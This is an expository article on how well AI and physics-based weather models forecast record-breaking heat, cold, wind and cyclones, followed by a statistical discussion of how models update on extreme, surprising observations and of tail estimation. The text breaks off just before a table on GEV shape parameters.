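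A 2024 storm in Dubai dropped about twice the largest rainfall in the region's training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to similar events elsewhere in the global training data, and calls it "translocation" to distinguish it from extrapolation. The storm was therefore much less unusual for a model trained on the whole globe than for anyone relying on Dubai's records alone.

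### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested many more events. For each land location and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and looked for later values beyond them. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. These records are far from independent, because a single heatwave can break records at many neighboring locations.

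Averaged over all days in 2020, three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. But HRES was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

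The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an observation beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the local training data. The same network predicts higher temperatures in hotter places, so the cap can't be a hard limit on its output like that of a random forest. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports a related cold bias in FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, which appeared almost only in their hottest predictions. Their training data were centered some 25 to 30 years before the period they were predicting, and the climate had warmed by then.

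Individual events suggest that AI models often get the place and time right but the size wrong. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe several cases in their review of 73 studies, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. For the record rainfall in the Chinese province of Henan in 2021, the AI model GraphCast located the rain better than the physics-based model HRES but underestimated the total. In December 2022, a cold front on the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its arrival time better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but they didn't reproduce its extreme temperature contrast. The AI models may have learned the typical speed of such fronts, which would have improved their timing without capturing what was unusual about this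 one.

Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models do. They add that almost all of this evidence comes from deterministic models, which issue a single forecast for each time and place. This matters because a good single forecast can look bad on record days for purely statistical reasons.

### Why a perfect forecast looks too low on record days

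Deterministic models are commonly trained to minimize squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given everything known when the forecast is made, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A perfect forecast of the mean would be 38 °C, even though there would be a 6.7% chance of breaking a record of 41 °C.

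Now consider many such days and keep only those that broke the record. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the outcomes above a threshold u is

μ + σ × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z = (u − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the probability below z. With u = 41, z is 1.5 and the fraction is 0.1295/0.0668 = 1.94. The record days average 38 + 2 × 1.94 = 41.9 °C, so the perfect forecast is about 3.9 °C too low on those days. It is about 0.3 °C too high on the remaining days, and the errors cancel over all days.

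The gap widens as the selection becomes stricter. On days above 42 °C, the forecast is 4.7 °C too low, and on days above 43 °C it is 5.6 °C too low. The increase is almost linear, much like the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, but no cap is involved here. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a perfect mean forecast, selecting more extreme outcomes never reduces the average underprediction. Counts of forecast records are also too low. Before either cutoff is applied, the mean forecast never exceeds 41 °C, although 6.7% of the outcomes do.

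This weakens the evidence for a cap, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same distribution, independent of the actual outcome, its forecasts for the record days would also average 38 °C, which is 3.9 °C too low. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, would be 4.4 °C, compared with 4.0 °C for the mean forecast. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may have contained better information about those days, produced extreme forecasts more often in general, or benefited from the data used to score it.

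Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection with an additional check on cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Selecting on the forecasts avoids the problem, because when a perfect mean forecast is 42 °C, the outcomes also average 42 °C. HRES still had smaller errors, even though GraphCast had the advantage of being fine-tuned on data that included 2020. However, this check used far fewer cases and excluded every record that either model missed.

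### Scores that count every day

Judging forecasts only on record days also rewards exaggeration. In the example, a forecaster who predicted 42 °C every day would be almost exactly right on average on the record days but 4 °C too hot overall. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The remedy is to score probability forecasts over all days with a proper score, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they state the probabilities they believe.

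Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurs can reward exaggeration. The Brier score, for example, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives the true 6.7% chance of a record and another always says 50%. The second scores better on record days alone, with 0.25 against 0.87, but worse over all days, with an average of 0.25 against 0.06, because the average includes false alarms.

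The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to a whole distribution by adding up the squared errors over all possible thresholds. To focus on records, one can count only thresholds above the old record u:

∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, x is the observed value, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score remains proper because u is fixed in advance and every day counts.

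Such scores need probabilities, which a deterministic model doesn't provide. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) obtained them by applying the same statistical adjustment to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For each model, the adjustment is based on which outcomes tended to follow higher or lower forecasts. If 42 °C usually follows a forecast of 39 °C, the adjusted forecast puts its probability near 42 °C. After the adjustment, the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds.

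That result shows that the AI forecasts responded to approaching extremes, even if their predicted values were too mild. It doesn't show that they could have predicted the right values, because the adjustment was fitted to the same 2020 outcomes used to score it, so the information about the size of the records came from the observations.

### Newer AI models on record heat, cold and wind

Newer AI models produce ensemble forecasts, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes, so they can assign a probability to a record even when their average forecast is below it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. For heat records forecast three days ahead,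 WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. Even 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast too low a temperature for London on July 19, 2022.

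But a simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of records it missed to between 9% and 16%. Many of its misses therefore came from local biases and too narrow a spread, and these are little evidence about whether AI models can extrapolate. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the AI models. For records three days ahead, its score was only 14% better than the original ensemble's.

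The AI advantage shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days. It also varied by region. For record heat in Australia and the southern midlatitudes and polar regions, GenCast was only 1% to 2% better than the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also for 2022, and included cold and wind. Two days ahead, the AI models' CRPS above the record was 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% better for heat and 9% to 17% better for cold. For wind two days ahead, three models were 16% to 19% better, while a small version of GenCast was 29% worse.

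They also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps scaled to the year-to-year standard deviation of each location's monthly extreme. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the AI models' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to between 55% and 62%. This looks like the opposite of what would happen if the models' forecasts were capped. In ten-day wind forecasts, however, two of the three better models fell about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble at two standard deviations beyond the record.

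The growing advantage for heat comes mostly from days when no record fell. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI models gained by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 observations were that hot, and on those WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the ensemble's. This doesn't make WeatherNext 2 the worse model, because selecting only those cases brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Still, the 55% to 62% figure provides little direct evidence about predicting extraordinary heat when it occurs.

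The improvement on real events was clearer for cold. Two days ahead and at the same depth, all four AI models did better on the 203 observations that were that cold. WeatherNext 2's average score on them (lower is better) was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

### Cyclones: better tracks, weak winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They measured how much probability each ensemble placed near a storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data for comparison, and an operational version of GenCast beat it on 78%. On 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble 68% of the time and FourCastNet 3, a probabilistic successor to FourCastNet,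 did so 58% of the time.

Both AI models in the 2025 comparison underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The storms in the AI forecasts had a realistic relation between pressure and wind, with stronger winds where the pressure was lower, but their winds were too weak and their pressure too high.

ERA5 underestimates the winds of strong cyclones, so models trained on it learn from storms that are too weak. The two models were later fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational data, in which storms are stronger, yet their forecast intensities stayed closer to ERA5's. The models' underestimate therefore needn't come from a failure to extrapolate, but it does suggest that fine-tuning on newer data can leave an old bias partly in place. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance to ERA5 doesn't prove that ERA5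 caused the bias.

### The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking

No perfect record exists of the temperature or wind at every location, so researchers score forecasts against either ERA5 or HRES-fc0. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, and it draws on newer observations and a newer version of ECMWF's model than ERA5 does. The two datasets often differ on which cases are records. In the data that Wessel and colleagues used for 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 record-heat cases and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

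Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison of deterministic models on a coarser grid to see how much this matters. The table shows root-mean-square errors of forecasts made two days ahead for the same records, which they identified using ERA5. Only the data used to measure the errors change.

| Records | HRES, scored on ERA5 | GraphCast, scored on ERA5 | HRES, scored on HRES-fc0 | GraphCast, scored on HRES-fc0 |
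|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, HRES and GraphCast are each more accurate than the other when both are scored against the data closest to their own. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own reference, which corresponds to 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast on heat. They also compared operational AI models with HRES using HRES-fc0 as the reference for both, and HRES was again more accurate. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the check on cases where both models forecast a heat record. HRES was more accurate when both were scored against HRES-fc0, but GraphCast was more accurate when both were scored against ERA5. The claim that AI models are worse on record temperatures is therefore much weaker than it first appeared.

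The result for wind is more robust, since HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference. Part of its lead may come from forecasting strong winds more often. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and GraphCast forecast 1,210, while ERA5 contained 2,676. Only about 25% of the wind records HRES forecast also appeared in ERA5, compared with 62% of those GraphCast forecast.

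The newer AI ensembles are sensitive to the reference as well. Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0 for their main results. Against ERA5, the advantage of WeatherNext 2 and GenCast on record heat became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. They also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent reference. Against these, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble at three days and 19% better at three and a half days, when most of the forecasts were for daytime. All the models missed more records when checked against the stations. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of the physics-based one.

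### A new local record or a new kind of event

In the October studies, AI ensembles estimated the probability of breaking local records better than the physics-based ensemble did for heat in 2022, and mostly for cold. The studies don't show how the same models would handle a kind of event entirely absent from their training data.

A local record can still fall within the range of a model's training data. Because these studies set a separate record for each month, a record for March may be a normal temperature for June at the same location. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a new local record may also resemble conditions elsewhere in the training data, as in Dubai. Wessel and colleagues counted any value above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained on data through 2021, so some of these records may not have been new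 to the model. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records using data through 2021.

The cyclone study has the same limitation, because the training data of all three AI models included strong cyclones. These models are comparable to the FourCastNet networks that Sun and colleagues trained on complete data, which also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. The study therefore doesn't contradict their finding that networks trained without any strong cyclones couldn't learn to forecast them from weaker ones. Selection on outcomes doesn't explain that finding, because all their networks were tested on the same 20 storms and only those trained without strong cyclones failed so badly.

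Whether a probabilistic global model would fail in the same way is still unknown. Sun and colleagues expect it would, because such models learn in a similar way, and Zhang and colleagues expect similar difficulties because these models train on the same history. Neither group tested this. Wessel and colleagues say the work still needed includes experiments that remove extreme events and retrain the model.

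The closest existing experiment is in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which describes StormGen, a model that generates possible storms from their initial rainfall. Its developers removed from the training data the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey (2017). They then generated 32 versions of each removed storm, and many fell within the removed range of duration and peak intensity.

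This shows that a probabilistic model can produce more extreme combinations than any in its training data. But StormGen received an instruction to generate a storm of the extreme type, and a forecaster would not know in advance that such a storm was coming. The experiment also removed the most extreme combinations of two properties, so the training data could still have contained very long storms and very intense ones separately. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed all strong tropical cyclones from their training data.

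Another result suggests that probabilistic models can drift back toward familiar conditions. *WIND* (2026) describes a diffusion model, which generates weather by gradually turning random noise into a realistic state. When started from an artificially warmed atmosphere, the model drifted back toward its training climate and kept only about half of the warming signal that a guided version maintained. The guidance fixed the global average temperature and left the local weather free. FourCastNet's forecasts similarly moved back toward the training data even when the input already contained an unusual state, a storm below 988 hPa.

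## How a model weighs an observation it had counted as nearly impossible

A weather network such as FourCastNet has no explicit procedure for revising beliefs. For statistical models that do have one, we can calculate how much a very surprising observation changes their estimates. The size of the change depends heavily on assumptions the modeler made beforehand, often without thinking about extremes.

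### A probability of zero never changes

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is zero, the posterior probability is also zero for any evidence the model considers possible. Suppose someone is certain that a coin is fair and then sees 30 heads in a row. A two-headed coin would make that run about a billion times more probable, but multiplying a prior of zero by a billion still gives zero. If the person had given a two-headed coin a prior probability of one in a million, 20 heads would have raised it to about 51% and 30 heads to 99.9%.

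The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that people should assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or logically true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken." Lindley would leave one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because if he gave it a probability of 0, astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change his mind.

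Models can break this rule by accident. A forecast based on a histogram of past values gives zero probability to every empty bin. A normal distribution gives every range of values some probability in theory, but in standard double-precision arithmetic its density rounds to exactly zero about 39 standard deviations from the mean. Programs can avoid this rounding by working with logarithms.

If every hypothesis in the model rules out the observation, its total probability, P(E), is also zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The observation has refuted the whole model, and Bayes' rule can't be used to choose a replacement.

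### Adding a possibility nobody had considered

Never having thought of an event differs from giving it zero probability. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that someone who gives an event zero probability would be willing to bet everything against it. Someone unaware of the event has no opinion about it or its opposite.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for how people update their beliefs when they become aware of something new. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover this case because it only removes possibilities, and a discovery adds them. One of the paper's examples comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but had not considered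 that the bowls could help spread it.

In this theory, a possible state of the world specifies one consequence for every available action. Two actions and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Karni and Vierø's rule is that the old events keep their relative probabilities:

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are events the person already knew about. Suppose a bank gave 60% to growth and 40% to a mild recession, and now gives 10% to a collapse it had never imagined. The old probabilities shrink in proportion, to 54% and 36%.

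The bank most needs a probability for the collapse, but the rule doesn't determine whether that should be 1%, 10% or 50%. Reserving some probability for the unknown in advance can partly remedy this. In an example from Schipper, a person drawing balls from an urn gives 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some new color. After a green ball appears, the person can leave red and blue unchanged and divide the reserved quarter, giving 1/16 to green and 3/16 to colors still unseen. The rule also allows other divisions, so the forecast for green still depends on judgment.

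Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both. One could keep the rule that the old ratios stay fixed by splitting the change into two steps, first adding the party with those ratios intact and then learning from it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial because nothing happens between the steps to explain the second one.

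In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) also separates two stages, but for another reason. He argues that a theory must describe how the set of possibilities changes before it can specify which probabilities should stay fixed.

The objection matters for black swans. When house prices fell across many US states at once, the fall gave insurers a new outcome to consider and showed that the states' housing markets were linked. This discovery changed the relative probabilities of outcomes insurers already knew about, such as heavy defaults in one state or in two.

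In experiments reported in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024), participants didn't systematically depart from the ratios between their earlier probabilities when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their old model.

### Switching to another model after a surprise

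*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) describes a rule for replacing a model. A person gives each of several candidate models a weight and uses only the one with the largest weight. If that model gave a new observation a probability above a chosen threshold, the person updates it by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the person updates the weights of all the candidates by Bayes' rule and adopts the model that now has the largest weight.

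Suppose an investor gives 90% weight to a calm-market model, in which a crash has a probability of 0.1%, and 10% to a turbulent-market model, in which it has a probability of 5%. The calm model's probability is below the 1% threshold, so a crash makes the investor reconsider which model to use. Whether the investor switches depends on the updated weights. The calm model's weight is now proportional to 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and the turbulent model's to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This gives the turbulent model 85% of the weight, so the investor switches. If the calm model had started with 99%, it would still have 66% after the crash, and the investor would keep it.

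An investor who had averaged the two models from the start would have reached the same weights without a threshold. Ortoleva's rule describes someone who relies on one model until it fails badly, as many institutions do. The rule works even if that model gave the crash zero probability, but its formal definition requires that some model on the list gave it a positive probability, so the rule can't supply an explanation nobody had listed.

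Choosing a single model can also have the odd effect of making a person switch to a view they had thought improbable, without any evidence against the one they favored. Schipper found this by combining Ortoleva's rule with Karni and Vierø's. Suppose a person is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another, then learns of a new possibility. The favored set can be extended to include it in ten ways, each with 9% of the confidence. If the other set has only one extension, that extension keeps the full 10%, more than any of the others, so the person adopts it.

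Departing from Bayes' rule also exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) showed that these losses are small if the person changes models only rarely. However, *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) showed that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the process that produces the data.

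### A compromise between two sources that disagree

Most surprises are possible under the model but extremely improbable. Suppose a model's estimate of a quantity θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor that reports θ plus normal noise with variance 1 gives a reading of 10. Under the model, readings have mean 0 and variance 2, so the probability of a reading of 10 or more is about 1 in 1.3 trillion.

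With normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights the prior and the sensor reading by the inverse of their variances. Both variances are 1, so the new estimate is 5, halfway between them, with variance 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. But 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the reading. The natural explanations are that the sensor failed and θ is still near 0, or that θ is near 10, and the model now gives both almost no probability.

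The model's estimate is also no less certain than it would be after an ordinary reading, because a reading of 1 would leave the same variance of 0.5. The model would still assign a probability of only about 1 in 45,000 to the sensor reporting 10 or more again.

Heavy tails change the result greatly. The table shows where the estimate peaks when a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have variance 1, replaces one of the two distributions.

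| Reading | Both normal | Student t noise, normal prior | Student t prior, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 | 9.48 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05 | 99.95 |

With heavy-tailed noise, the reading of 10 has little effect on the model's estimate. The estimate peaks at 1.77, for a reading of about 3.2, and then falls back toward 0 as readings become more extreme. A reading of 10 moves the estimate less than a reading of 1 does. With a heavy-tailed prior, the estimate instead moves close to the sensor's reading.

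A t distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so using it for the noise means assuming that the sensor is sometimes much less accurate than usual. When a reading of 10 arrives, the most plausible explanation is that this was one of those times, and the model weights the reading as if its noise had a variance of about 18 instead of 1. Using a t distribution for the prior means assuming that the earlier estimate may have been poor.

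If both distributions are heavy-tailed, the result has two equal peaks, at 0.2 and 9.8, and is about 25 times lower at 5 than at either peak. The two peaks correctly represent uncertainty about which source is wrong, but a program that reports only the average would still print 5.

### Which source the model gives up

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the use of heavy tails for such conflicts to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, with a formal theory following in the 1970s. Philip Dawid gave general conditions in 1973. For a single reading x and noise with density f, consider the ratio

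f(x − θ)/f(x),

which compares how well θ and 0 explain the reading. If this ratio approaches 1 for every fixed θ as x grows, and the prior's tail is sufficiently lighter than the noise's, the posterior approaches the prior. An extreme enough reading fits all the values that the prior considers plausible about equally well, so it can't help choose among them.

For the t noise above and θ = 1, the ratio is 1.67 at a reading of 10 and 1.05 at a reading of 100. For normal noise, it is about 13,000 at 10 and keeps growing, so a more extreme reading shifts the posterior further. If the prior has the heavier tail, the model discounts the prior instead of the reading, and the posterior settles around the reading. Anthony O'Hagan extended the theory to samples of several observations in 1979. He called distributions that allow a model to reject an extreme observation outlier-prone, and showed that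 the normal distribution isn't one of them.

With tails between these two extremes, the model partly rejects the observation. If the noise has exponential tails and variance 1, any sufficiently distant reading shifts the normal prior by about 1.41, whether the reading is 10 or 10,000.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, reviewed fifty years of such results and found they did not yet cover models as complex as those used in practice. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) gives a simpler proof for a broad class of regression models, which predict an outcome from several inputs. These theorems describe the limit as an observation becomes infinitely extreme, so they don't settle how a model should treat one that is merely very surprising.

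The choice of tail is also hard to justify from past data. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi discuss clinical trials that use earlier trials as prior information. They point out that earlier trials can provide substantial information about a prior's center and spread but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the new trial disagrees with the earlier ones. They prefer heavy-tailed priors, which discard irrelevant earlier results, and suggest calling the usual light-tailed priors "dogmatic." That preference suits a trial whose data the researchers trust. If a faulty instrument is the more likely problem, a heavy-tailed prior would make the model abandon a good estimate.

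### More readings, and doubts about their source

A model that hardly changes after one extreme reading can still learn from several. The next table continues the example with a normal prior and repeated readings of exactly 10.

| Readings of 10 so far | Normal noise | Student t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 9.2 |

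With t noise, the highest peak moves slowly at first, then jumps from 3.9 to 9.2 at the sixth reading, because one large error is believable but six of the same size and direction are not. The calculation assumes independent errors. A sensor stuck at 10 would also produce six identical readings, so readings from six different sensors would be much better evidence.

Noor and Yang (2026) study doubt about the source in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*. Under Bayes' rule, an observation's effect on the odds depends only on how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a crisis and calm are equally probable at first, a news report that is twice as probable in a crisis raises the probability of a crisis to 67%. This holds whether the report appears 20% of the time in a crisis and 10% in calm periods, or 0.2% and 0.1%.

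If there is also a 5% chance that the source is unreliable and would publish this report 5% of the time in either case, the common report still raises the probability of a crisis to 66%, but the rare one raises it only to 56%. A report that was improbable under both hypotheses is evidence that the source is unreliable. Noor and Yang's example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which may be more likely to be a scam than a real request. This reasoning protects people from false reports, but it also leads them to discount true reports of unprecedented events.

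### Gates and robust losses

Engineers often make the same choice with an explicit cutoff. A tracking filter, such as the Kalman filter used in navigation, predicts each reading and then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error. Many of these filters also have a gate that discards any reading too far from the prediction. In the example, the predicted reading has a standard deviation of 1.41, so a gate at three standard deviations discards anything beyond about 4.2, and the reading of 10 has no effect on the estimate.

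This works well when the reading is faulty. But if θ has really jumped to 10 and stays there, the filter will reject every correct reading that follows until its uncertainty grows enough to admit one. Suppose the filter adds 0.1 to its variance at each step to allow for drift in θ. The gate then widens enough to admit a reading of 10 after about 90 more steps, and the estimate jumps to about 9.1. If the filter makes no allowance for drift, the gate never widens and the filter rejects these readings permanently.

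Many models use a robust loss instead of a gate. A loss function measures how bad each error is, and fitting the model means minimizing the total. Suppose a program fits a single constant to ten readings, nine of which are 0 and one of which is 10. Squared error gives the average, 1. The Huber loss grows only linearly beyond a chosen point, which limits the influence of a distant reading. With that point set at 1, the estimate is 0.11. Tukey's bisquare loss is flat beyond its cutoff, so at the usual setting the reading of 10 has no influence and the estimate is 0.

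These losses correspond closely to assumptions about noise. Squared error corresponds to normal noise and the Huber loss to noise with exponential tails, while the bisquare loss gives distant readings even less weight than t noise does. All of them can be sensible when extremes are usually errors. But engineers choose the loss before training, and it then treats the first sign of a real change like any other outlier.

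### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story about such a cutoff concerns the ozone hole. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone, to about 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole region since 1978. According to the popular account, NASA missed the hole because its software had thrown away the low readings as errors.

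Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data at NASA, have given a different account. The software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept them. In July 1984, while checking data from the previous October, the team noticed many marked readings over Antarctica. They compared these with measurements from the ground station at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units but later turned out to be wrong. The team had submitted its findings to a scientific meeting before the British paper appeared, but Bhartia did not present them until August 1985.

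The cutoff therefore contributed to a delay, but the software kept the readings. The team could see that the low values formed a pattern in one region and season, which isolated instrument errors would not explain. Comparing them with data from the South Pole was a reasonable test, but it relied on a faulty measurement. If the program had deleted the readings, as in the popular account, the team could not have noticed the pattern or made the comparison.

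### Can black swans occur when nothing has changed?

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can occur even in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely events are and how much they matter. People often blame black swans on changes in the world since the data were collected. The paper uses the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and receives rewards.

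In this framework, one function distorts the rewards and another distorts the probabilities. A state-action pair is a black swan if it leads to a loss that the agent perceives as much smaller than it is, and if it has a small but positive probability that the agent perceives as zero. For example, an action might usually earn 5 but have a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Its true average is about −5, but an agent that treats the loss as impossible estimates an average of 5 and keeps choosing the action.

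According to the main theorem, an agent that gathers data through its distorted perception estimates the value it perceives more and more accurately. But under certain conditions, the gap between the perceived value and the true value stays above a positive lower bound, however long the agent observes. In the example, more data would bring the estimate closer to 5, not to −5. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents need to correct their perception as well as collect data, and to correct it more often when the distortion is large or the misjudged events are more frequent.

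The theorem assumes that the distortions stay fixed, so an agent that suffered the loss of 1,000 would still not learn that it can happen. The theorem therefore assumes a failure to learn and derives the consequences. The lower bound is also positive only if the misjudged losses begin at less than half the largest possible loss, so it gives no information if people misjudge only the most extreme losses.

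The evidence that people distort risks in this way is mixed even within the paper. In one example, a person pays a premium of 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. That person gives a rare loss more weight than its probability warrants, while the definition of a black swan requires giving it no weight.

Lee and colleagues' main historical example is Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed during that time. But a bank depends on investors' willingness to lend to it, so a change in their perception also changes the bank's situation. Lee and colleagues also show that any black swan can be classed as arising in an unchanging environment if the time interval is short enough, so whether the world counts as having changed depends partly on the period examined.

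The paper's case for the hypothesis is theoretical and doesn't show that neural networks or language models distort rare events in the required way. A trained network may give a rare loss too little probability only because it had few examples, and further training can correct that. The theorem's assumptions fit better when a fixed step alters the data before the model receives them. A filter that deletes extreme readings makes them look impossible, and clipping makes large losses look smaller. Collecting more data through the same step would then make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

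## How far one extreme event should move an estimate of risk

Nobody can repeat a record heatwave or a financial crisis, so anyone estimating the risk of the next one has to decide how much weight to give a single event. After the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, statisticians who left it out of the data got a model in which it was impossible. Economic forecasters had the opposite problem after March 2020, when treating the first months of the pandemic like any others distorted their forecasts for ordinary months.

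### A few extremes determine the shape of the tail

A record of 70 summers contains 70 annual maximum temperatures, but only a handful of them say much about a 1-in-100-year summer. To estimate risks near or beyond the edge of the record, statisticians usually fit a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which extreme value theory derives as the natural form for the largest of many values. The probability that a year's maximum is at most x is

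F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. The return period of x is 1/(1 − F(x)), the average wait for a year that exceeds it.

A positive shape parameter gives a heavy tail. A negative one gives an upper bound, because the expression in square brackets then shrinks as x rises and reaches zero at

x = μ − σ/ξ.

At that point F(x) equals 1, so the distribution leaves no probability for anything higher. Fits to temperature data often have a negative shape.

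The table shows how much depends on this parameter. The location is 32 °C and the scale is 1.6 °C in every row.

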